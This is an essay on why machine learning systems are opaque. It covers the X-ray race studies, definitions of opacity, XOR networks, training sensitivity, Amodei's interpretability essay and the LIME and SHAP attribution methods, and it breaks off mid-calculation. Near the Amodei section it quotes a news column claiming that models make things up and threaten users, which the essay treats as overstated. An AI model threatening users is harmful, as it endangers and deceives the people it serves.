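# Opacity of machine learning systems and the limits of explaining them

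## What it means to call a learning system opaque

In machine learning, people specify how a computer program should improve from examples and leave the details of its behaviour to that process. Programs made this way read X-rays, score loan applications, filter spam and answer questions in ordinary language. They are opaque in the sense that a person can have the program, watch it run, and still not know what matters to how it reaches its outputs. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that even computer scientists struggle to say why a system gives a certain output for a given input, or why some models do so well on new data.

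A case from medicine shows that a learning system can be opaque without being secret. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays alone, which radiologists generally take to be impossible. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, and they still performed well on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The main X-ray collections and the code are public, so anyone with the hardware can rerun the experiment and get the output.

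Gichoya and colleagues reported that they could not isolate the image features the networks used to identify race. They tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses scored 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and body build together scored about 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove bone barely changed the score. When the team cut the images into nine squares, a single square usually did almost as well as the whole image. The networks still worked when the team filtered out everything except fine texture, even after its radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

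The code, the data and the output were all available, but they didn't show why the system produced that output. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing how a network is created.

### How training works

A neural network consists of many small computing units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, and it goes on to neurons in the next layer. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $b$, the activation is

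$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

A common choice for $f$ leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer takes the input (for an X-ray, the brightness of each pixel), and the last layer gives the prediction. The weights and constants, which are the network's parameters, typically start as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless.

Training changes the parameters. In its most common form it needs examples with the right answers attached, and a measure of error: a formula that turns the gap between prediction and right answer into one number, $E$. For each batch of examples the computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. Then it moves every parameter a small step the way that lowers the error:

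$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch.

A single neuron, with $b$ and $f$ left out, shows the arithmetic. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.1, the output is 0.3. If the right answer is 1 and the error is the squared gap, the error is 0.49. A step with $\eta = 0.05$ moves the weights to 0.57 and 0.04, which raises the output to 0.65 and reduces the error to about 0.12. The second weight became 0.04 because the change lowered the error, not because anyone judged that the second input deserved that weight. A typical model has millions of such weights and the largest have trillions (Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*), far too many for anyone to follow the adjustments directly.

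When a bank's programmer writes a rule to refuse any loan whose repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income, the reason for a refusal is in the program before anyone applies, and the programmer can point to the line of code. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast the creators of a rule-based program, who fix its predictions, with the creators of a learning program, who fix only how it learns to make them. This distinction doesn't quite match the one between clear and opaque programs. A small decision tree, which is a learned sequence of yes-or-no questions, is easy to read, and a large program written by hand can be hard for even its own programmers to understand.

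### Opaque to whom, and when

Most of the philosophical debate starts from a definition that was written for computer simulations and predates today's networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t when at least one "epistemically relevant" element of the process is unknown to X at that time. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step as part of the justification, while another finds the same step too trivial to keep. Humphreys adds a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements.

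Under this definition, opacity depends on the person and the time. Suppose a hospital's network flags a chest X-ray as showing an enlarged heart. The engineer who trained the network knows which images it learned from and which measure of error it minimised. The patient knows neither, but he knows that he was too weak to stand and that the technician took the X-ray while he was lying in bed. Hearts tend to look bigger on such X-rays. If his position caused the flag, the patient knows something relevant that the engineer, who has only an image file, may not. The system is then opaque to both of them, but on different questions.

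Time matters just as much, as the X-ray puzzle shows. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the anatomy, kept only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, and found that race was still predictable. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way a hospital takes the picture affects what the networks pick up. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that puts the differences between two sets of medical images into words. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, then had the system compare the White and Asian patients about whom the classifier was more than 95% confident. They concluded that such predictions rest largely on non-biological confounders, meaning circumstances that are correlated with race in the data.

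This evidence is hard to reconcile with the 2022 work, which argued against imaging-related proxies partly because networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment did just as well. It is also weaker than it seems, because a difference between two sets of images only suggests what a classifier uses. Showing that the classifier uses a feature requires altering that feature and checking how the output changes. Still, the claim that nobody knows how the networks do it, which was fair in May 2022, is now too strong.

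Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the words "know" and "relevant" in this definition unclear. The definition does not specify whether X must know only that a step exists, what it does, or that its result is correct. It also does not specify how finely to divide the process into steps. If the steps are a few large computations, a scientist may well know all of them, and the process is then not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so not knowing them would not make the process opaque either. Relevance cannot simply depend on X's interests, because then nothing would be opaque to a person who did not care. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

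That version is better for comparing methods but worse for asking who could have noticed a fault and when, because it leaves out the individual person. The objection about relevance is valid, but one can answer it by stating the question being asked. An element is then relevant if the answer to that question depends on it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of whoever is trying to know it. Saying only that "the system is opaque" doesn't specify to whom, when, or with respect to what question, so two people can argue about the claim without actually disagreeing.

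### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

A learning system can be opaque for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity, using spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring as examples. In the first, a company or state keeps the workings secret, and the remedy is disclosure, either to everyone or to an inspector bound to confidentiality. In the second, the workings are open but the reader lacks the technical skill to follow them. Teaching can help, as can an expert who reads on the reader's behalf.

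The remaining source of opacity is the learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they work. Burrell traces it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Training searches through possible settings of the parameters, and each parameter is a dimension along which the search can move, so a network with ten million parameters is searched in ten million dimensions. The search keeps whatever lowers the error, and nothing in the basic procedure favours settings that divide into parts people have names for. Disclosing the system or teaching people to program does not remove this kind of opacity, because even an expert with full access faces it. Removing it requires either a simpler kind of model from the start or research that translates the learned computation into terms people can use. Without either, people can still test what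 the system does, but they will not know why it does it.

The X-ray networks are a nearly pure example of this mismatch. The code and most of the data were public, and a team of radiologists and computer scientists still found no answer. Disputes outside the laboratory usually involve more than one kind of opacity. If a lender publishes the weights of its credit model, the model is no longer secret, but a refused borrower still cannot tell from several million numbers why the loan was denied.

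### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what skilled people would know if a system were transparent to them. Creel identifies three things they would know about.

One kind of transparency, which Creel calls functional transparency, is knowing the algorithm, the overall procedure that turns inputs into outputs. People can lack it with genetic programming, in which a computer makes a pool of small programs, runs them on a task, swaps and randomly alters pieces of the ones that did best, and repeats. Users know what sort of program will come out, but it may be so long and odd that they cannot say what procedure it follows.

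Structural transparency means knowing how code carries out an algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical project, implemented the same model in two standard cosmology packages and compared the results. They found coding errors, including errors of integration, that the field had not known about, even though everyone knew which calculation the software should perform.

Finally, run transparency concerns one execution of the program, with its actual hardware and data. For example, on telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements. A physicist could not find this fault by studying the algorithm and the code, because it occurs in the hardware during the run.

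Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others, as happens with a trained network. Given the weights and an image, an engineer can compute every activation, which gives her a complete record of the run. In a sense, she also knows how the code produced the result. But she still cannot say what procedure the network has learned for telling one kind of image from another. Part of the confusion in public statements arises because "algorithm" can mean either the learning algorithm, which people wrote and understand, or the learned one, which nobody wrote. A company that says it knows exactly how its algorithm works may be telling the truth only about the learning algorithm.

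### What an explanation explains

Following one input through to its output does not make the whole model transparent. As Creel notes, some inputs trigger an immediate error message, and their path is easy to trace but uninformative about all the others. Explaining why a network gave one X-ray its score also differs from explaining what the network responds to across X-rays in general. A correct answer to either question can leave the other open, since a metal necklace might explain the score for one patient and play no part for the next thousand. A third question is why training on those X-rays produced a network with those sensitivities. These questions are all about the network, whereas why X-rays of different groups of patients differ at all is a question about hospitals, machines and bodies. Buijsman and Durán call an answer to that last kind of question an explanation of the phenomenon,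 and distinguish it from an explanation of the process that led to a prediction.

Good record-keeping seems like it should answer the question about training. The language model OLMo is a fair test because its builder, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data along with the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes one of the model's answers and finds passages that also appear word for word in the training text, which contains about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The search takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, the model correctly solved a math competition problem, and a line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the training data.

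Liu and colleagues rightly warn that finding the line in a training document does not show that the document caused the model to produce it. The model might have learned to produce the same line from thousands of other worked examples, even if that document had been deleted. Methods exist for estimating how much each training example influenced an output, but they require too much computation to use on data of this size. So searching the complete training text, which takes seconds, does not show how training produced the answer.

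A verbatim match is convincing, but that doesn't make it a faithful explanation. An explanation is plausible when people find it convincing and faithful when it matches what the system computed, and neither property guarantees the other. The bone-density explanation in the X-ray case would have been highly plausible to a radiologist, because earlier studies had found higher average bone density in Black patients and bone is what X-rays show best. Yet with the brightest pixels clipped, the networks still scored 0.96 for Black patients in one of the collections. This result counts strongly against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Gichoya and colleagues had no way to check for leftover bone in the images. Beisbart and Räz cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that explanations constructed after the fact for black-box models are often unreliable and can mislead.

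At the other extreme, a printout of every multiplication between the pixels and the score would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it. Showing an explanation to people tests whether it is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the thing it names and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

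## Why a network's builders cannot read its reasons from its parameters

Some neural networks are small enough to read, such as one that computes exclusive-or. This rule takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. According to the textbook chapter *The XOR Problem*, it is the simplest function of yes-or-no inputs that a network cannot compute without a hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

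To prove this, suppose a single neuron gives 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. It must give 0 when both inputs are 0, so $b$ cannot be positive. It must give 1 when only one input is 1, so $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ are both positive, and so is their sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. Subtracting $b$ from that sum cannot lower it, because $b$ is not positive, so $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is positive too. The neuron therefore gives 1 when both inputs are 1, when it should give 0.

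Two hidden neurons are enough to get it right. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, describe a network with this layout, and the following values make it work:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The network has nine parameters. The four input weights are all 1, the constants of the hidden neurons are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output constant is 0.

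| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y = h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In this network, $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, and $h_2$ is above zero only when both are on, in which case the output subtracts two from the count. If this explanation is right, changing the −2 to 0 should make the network answer 2 when both inputs are on and leave its other answers unchanged, and it does. But the explanation is not in any one of the nine numbers, because the −2 cancels the count only as a result of what $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute.

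These values are easy to read because a person chose them. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same textbook, notes that in 1969 people could design such weights by hand if they already knew the target function, but had no broadly effective way to find them automatically. Training now finds them automatically, and the results need not be whole numbers or have tidy roles. Boge notes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that even in rather small networks, it isn't clear at first what the individual units do.

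### From nine parameters to 100 billion

Reading 100 billion parameters at one a second, without sleep, would take about 3,200 years. A team of 3,200 people could finish in a year, but each would know only a tiny share of the numbers. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the limit with film reviews. If a model rates a short review as positive, someone can explain that four positive words outweigh two negative ones, or that eight outweigh four. Once thousands of words count, the same kind of explanation becomes a list too long for anyone to hold in mind.

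A network's size is a bigger problem because people can't interpret its parameters one at a time. The effect of each parameter depends on the others. In the exclusive-or network, switching $x_1$ on raises the output from 0 to 1 if $x_2$ is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if $x_2$ is on, so $x_1$ has no single effect on the output. Boge and Grünke give a larger example, a network that physicists built to sort particle collisions, with five hidden layers of 300 neurons each. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, there are 360,000 weights between the hidden layers but about 2.4 trillion paths through them. How much a path matters for a given input depends on the activations along it.

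Information about one thing is usually spread over many neurons. Ten neurons that can each be on or off can form 1,024 different patterns, and training can make use of these patterns instead of assigning one neuron to each thing. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them one by one does not work well. Boge describes a case in which physicists had to find out indirectly what a network had learned. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell collisions involving a new particle from ordinary ones. No weight in the network is labelled "mass", so they statistically erased the information about the masses of short-lived intermediate particles from the data. The network then failed, which shows that it depended on this information but not how it represented it.

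The parameters are also hard to interpret because many different settings of them produce the same behaviour. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$, along with their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the output. A hidden layer with $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons and a 615-digit number for 300. Doubling all the numbers going into $h_2$ and halving the weight coming out also leaves the output unchanged, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

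Those changes leave the procedure intact, but other settings replace it. Consider

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

This network also computes exclusive-or, but without counting. One neuron detects that $x_1$ is on without $x_2$, the other detects the reverse, and the output adds them. The two networks give the same output for all four combinations of on and off, so testing only those combinations cannot distinguish them. If both inputs are 0.5, however, the counting network gives 1 and this one gives 0.

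The same fixed parameters can be read in more than one way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on exclusive-or. They listed every part of the network that computes the function perfectly on its own and, for each part, every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that fits their activations. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 readings each. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for each in the network. By the field's standard causal test, the network implemented both perfectly, each in several places.

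The number of readings may depend more on the tests than on the network, since stricter criteria could eliminate some of them. Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up on a unique explanation and accepting any that lets people predict or control the network. They could count the alternatives only because the network was tiny. Someone who finds a reading that fits part of a large language model usually doesn't know how many others would fit equally well.

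Every parameter got its value during training, but the history of that training can be too long for a person to read for reasons. A run of a million steps on 100 billion parameters can make $10^{17}$ adjustments, and reading those at one a second would take about three billion years. The record is also often incomplete. Søgaard notes that developers may not store the order of the training examples, or may delete it afterwards, and Boge and Grünke argue that nobody can work backwards from the final parameters to the steps that led to them.

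### Which of these properties is enough

Søgaard considers which obstacles would be enough on their own to cause either of two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output $y$ for input $x$. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from the training data. A doctor can similarly explain a cancer diagnosis by referring to the patient's scan ("this patch looks like a tumour") or to the doctor's own experience ("your symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer").

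To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone agrees is clear, such as a small decision tree. One of the trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. This is exclusive-or again (red or a box, but not both), and it is easy to follow.

| Property | Example | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
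|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree with millions of nested questions | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a smooth scale | A small tree that asks about height and age | No | No |
| Non-linearity: effects that don't simply add up | The tree for cylinders and boxes | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal quantities with no set meaning | A tree that combines volume and density into one quantity | No | No |
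| Incrementality: training in batches whose order matters | A network with two parameters | No | Yes |

Size is not enough for training-opacity, because the parameters of some huge models are simple statistics of the data that anyone can recompute, such as how often a word appears in positive reviews. Incrementality is not enough for inference-opacity, because a network's random starting numbers could, with a tiny but non-zero probability, be exactly the numbers that another network reached by training. The two networks would then be equally easy or hard to read, although only one had been trained.

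One could object that networks are hard to understand because they combine these properties. Søgaard replies that many networks lack at least one of them. Some other methods, such as certain collections of decision trees that learn from data as it arrives, are large, instrumental and incremental, yet small versions are easy to follow. He also reports finding no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and proposes the bold hypothesis that none exists.

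The results of Méloux and colleagues cast doubt on that hypothesis. Their network had only six hidden neurons, yet the standard tests could not determine which procedure it used. Whether that makes it inference-opaque depends on how strictly we read "say why". Showing that size is sufficient for inference-opacity also does not establish Søgaard's conclusion that inference-opacity "stems from" size. A model with a million independent word scores and a network with a million interacting weights are both too large to take in, but a person can check any one of the word scores and know what it means, which is not true of the network's weights. Søgaard accepts that interactions add to the complexity.

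If size is the problem, the natural remedy is a smaller substitute. Engineers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network of a million parameters still has 50,000 left. Søgaard compares going further to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: half a page has to leave out more than a full page. He writes the trade-off as a search for the substitute that minimises

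$$\sum_i \ell(y^a_i, y^o_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_a \rVert_0,$$

where $y^o_i$ is the original's output for input $i$, $y^a_i$ is the substitute's, and $\ell$ measures the gap between them. The last term counts the substitute's non-zero parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity matters. He calls a small gap "faithfulness", but the formula compares only outputs. The two exclusive-or networks would have no gap at all on the four allowed inputs, and a description of how one of them works would be false of the other.

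### Learning opacity

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that more complete training records would not solve the problem. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and what happens as they do, such as why one run settles down and another never does. Researchers often have the learning rule, the data and the code, which together determine the process, and still don't understand it. Stein and Raidl attribute this to properties that training shares with complex systems in nature, in which many parts interact and order arises without central control.

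One such property is sensitivity to the starting point. Population biologists study the rule $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$, where $x_n$ is the size of a population in generation $n$. After ten steps, the rule gives about 0.530 if the starting value is 0.51 and about 0.996 if it is 0.52. Networks are most sensitive to how their random starting weights are drawn. Stein and Raidl cite work by He and colleagues (2015) in which a network trained successfully when its starting weights came from one bell-shaped distribution but failed to train when they came from another that differed in a single parameter.

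Training also involves feedback. Each change to a weight depends on the slope of the error, which depends on all the other weights, so every change alters the slope again. For realistic networks, researchers struggle to find a useful formula that predicts the outcome. They run the training and generalise from what they see, so their conclusions can suffer from the usual weaknesses of experiments, such as set-ups that favour the hoped-for result and poorly defined concepts.

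Finally, the outcome of training is sensitive to the data and their order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017), an invisible change to one training image flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Weather forecasters face similar sensitivity, but they also work with imprecise measurements and imperfect models. Network researchers have the exact rule and can have the exact starting values. According to Stein and Raidl, they lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to tell roughly what a set-up will do without running it. Because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, removing them would change the learning itself. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that building interpretable models from the outset might be the only realistic way to reduce opacity.

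The evidence shows only that people are bad at predicting the course of training, but networks' sensitivity to starting weights is now better understood. Kaiming He and colleagues derived their recipe by calculating how the size of signals changes from layer to layer, and the calculation explained why the other recipe failed. Unpredictable training also does not make the finished network unreadable. If Søgaard's thought experiment is right, how hard a network is to read depends only on its parameters, however it got them.

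### Whether the opacity is permanent

People who call a network a black box sometimes mean that nobody knows how it works yet, and sometimes that nobody ever could. Boge and Grünke separate these claims by adding a third level to Humphreys's opacity and essential opacity. Let $R(i,X,t)$ mean that element $i$ of a process is relevant to agent $X$ at time $t$, and $K(X,i,t)$ that $X$ knows it then. Leaving out a term for the agent's nature, their three levels are:

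- Opaque to $X$ at $t$: $X$ does not know some relevant element at that time, $\exists i\,[R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)]$.
- Essentially opaque to $X$: this is so at every time, as long as $X$ keeps the same nature, $\forall t\,\exists i\,[R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)]$.
- Fundamentally opaque: this is so for every agent, whatever its nature, at every time, $\forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,[R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)]$.

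Essential opacity requires that a person always lacks some knowledge of the system, but it need not always be the same knowledge. For example, a person could look up any weight in a large network and still never know all the weights at once.

Boge and Grünke argue that machine learning is not fundamentally opaque. They appeal to Laplace's demon, an imagined intelligence like a human one but vastly more powerful, which could compute every step of training and every step from input to output if given the starting weights and the data. Bohmian versions of quantum theory offer a better candidate for fundamental opacity, because in them a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment can reveal. The opacity of networks is contingent, meaning it depends on the limits of the agents who study them. People can extend those limits by dividing the work among specialists or using tools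 they understand.

However, Boge and Grünke acknowledge that carrying out a procedure is not the same as understanding it. They connect insight with being able to tell what a procedure does without going through it. The demon's complete list of steps would be an excellent basis for such insight but would not amount to it.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls opacity "shallow" when an institution could explain a decision but doesn't tell the person affected, "standard" when the experts don't know either, and "deep" when even the experts cannot possibly know. His argument for deep opacity is about data and privacy, not about whether anyone can decipher a network's weights. Before releasing a set of records, an analyst may need to know what someone could learn from it. The analyst can establish what a particular method reveals, but not what future methods will reveal or what someone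 could learn by combining the records with others. A person's nationality may reveal little in general, but it can identify that person if it is rare in the data.

That is a good reason to distrust promises of anonymity, but it does not show that a network's procedure is unknowable. The uncertainty is about what people will do with the data later, not what a fixed network computes now. Even for data, Müller describes a partial remedy, differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise and mathematically guarantees that no method can recover individual records.

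The first argument that a network's opacity is not permanent is that people can inspect its internals. Søgaard points out that all of a network's computations are explicit and "could, in theory, be printed out", while no one can print out what happened in a doctor's brain. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, argues that "black box" conflates the claim that people can't look inside with the claim that they haven't finished understanding what they see. The first claim is true of a customer who can only send text to a model and get text back. Only the second is true of anyone who holds the weights, because they can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, which nobody calls a black box even though biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s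 and still argue about what it does.

The comparison can also encourage pessimism, since four decades with a complete wiring diagram did not settle how 302 neurons work, but artificial networks are easier to study. Their parameters give the exact strength of every connection, which the wiring diagram does not. Researchers can also record every activation, switch off any part, and rerun the same input as often as they like.

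Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) also supports the view that the science is unfinished. He argues that machine learning troubles scientists partly because of the opacity Humphreys defined and partly because they currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. For the exclusive-or network, "it counts the inputs and subtracts two if both are on" is such a description, but a list of nine numbers is not.

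The dispute therefore depends largely on whether large networks have short descriptions, and nobody has shown that they do in general. Most possible rules don't. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different rules for getting a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no inputs, and there are only enough short descriptions for a minute fraction of them. A network that does well on new data must have found some regularity, which is a reason to expect that people can briefly describe part of what it does, but not necessarily all of it. People who call the problem unfinished science are right that researchers can inspect every parameter, but they are optimistic if they mean that the science can be finished.

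This may matter less than it seems to someone who has to act now. Schliesser (2026) characterises opacity as a decision-maker's inability to survey the steps from input to output in time, whether physical reality or a weighing of costs and benefits causes it. A hospital that must decide this week whether to use a system gains little from knowing that a demon could understand it.

### What Amodei conceded

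In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that outsiders have good reason to worry about it. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

In the essay, he wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have no idea, "at a specific or precise level", why it chooses certain words over others or why it occasionally makes a mistake. This is a concession from the head of a company that sells such models, and it covers ordinary outputs as well as strange ones. He added that generative models, unlike ordinary software, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah.

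Developers do know some things about their models. In a footnote, Amodei says that they set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and he compares models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. He also reports that researchers know part of what happens inside models. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features (patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized model, though he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model went through an internal step for Texas before answering Austin.

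He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, so he did not say that the ignorance is permanent. When he made this forecast, his company was investing in the work and he was urging others to join. The forecast also falls short of full understanding, since a scan can detect a fault without explaining everything else.

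The word "unprecedented" is the weakest part of the statement. Boge argues that manufacturers of measuring instruments typically have only a limited knowledge of how their products work in detail, and rely on rules of thumb, testing and experience for the rest. How little a network's builders know seems new, as does having training rather than an engineer set the internal mechanism.

Others have since repeated the admission in stronger and weaker forms. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted it alongside OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that "We certainly have not solved interpretability." The column began by claiming that the companies don't know "exactly" why or how their models work, which is close to what Amodei had written. It ended by saying that models make things up and threaten users, and that "no one knows why". Amodei's essay does not support that stronger claim.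 A developer may not know precisely why a model produced a particular false sentence, yet still know a good deal about why models produce false sentences and have measured how often they do.

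## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

Someone who cannot read a network's parameters can still change its input and see how the output changes. For example, a bank's analyst can raise the income in an applicant's file, run the credit model again and check whether the score moves. Several popular explanation methods automate such experiments. Most need only the ability to run the model, so they apply to neural networks, collections of decision trees and any other model that outputs a number.

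Explanations computed from inputs and outputs are usually feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one output. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers often use "explanation" for a simpler model that approximates the original, while philosophers of science use it for a statement about causes. People can derive causal statements from the simpler model, but a model that approximates the original around one output is accurate only for a "slice" of the original.

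### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
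3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight the copies so that those closest to the original count most.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the recorded outputs, using only a few parts (ten, for example).

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the original model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, $z'$ lists which parts remain in that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight.

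The explanation depends heavily on the choice of $\pi_x$. The exclusive-or network gives 1 only when exactly one input is on. Suppose both are on. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting sum gives both inputs a weight of 0, as if the network used neither. If a copy counts half as much for each input switched off, both weights become −1/3. As the more distant copies count for less, the weights approach −1, which matches the result of switching off one input at a time.

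Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the gap between $f$ and $g$ on the altered copies and showing it to the user. An explanation can also use the wrong parts of the input. For example, a list of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour is in all of them.

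"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the method was faithful by applying it to simple classifiers of product reviews. These classifiers used at most ten words for any review, and the words were known in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. It also exposed a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

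### Sharing out the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different route with SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the members, and the winnings are the difference between this output and the model's average output. Let $v(S)$ be the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs in a set $N$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

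$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much $v$ changes when input $i$ is revealed. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of adding up credit that has three properties: the shares add up to the difference being explained, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. But the proof determines the shares only after someone has defined $v$, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist for these methods,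 describes that definition as often the most consequential choice.

For example, a lender's model might take two inputs, income and postcode, each coded as 0 or 1. Each is 1 for half of applicants, and the two always match. The model outputs the income value and does not use the postcode. For an applicant with both inputs equal to 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

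There are two common ways to fill in an input we are pretending not to know. The conditional version averages over real applicants who match the inputs we do know. The interventional version sets the known inputs and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any link between the known inputs and the drawn ones.

| Inputs known | Conditional $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
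| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Everyone whose postcode is 1 also has an income of 1, so the conditional average is 1. If we set the postcode to 1 and draw income from the whole population, half the draws are 0 and the average stays at 0.5.

With two inputs there are two orders, income first or postcode first, and each counts for half. The conditional shares are

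$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25.$$

The interventional shares are

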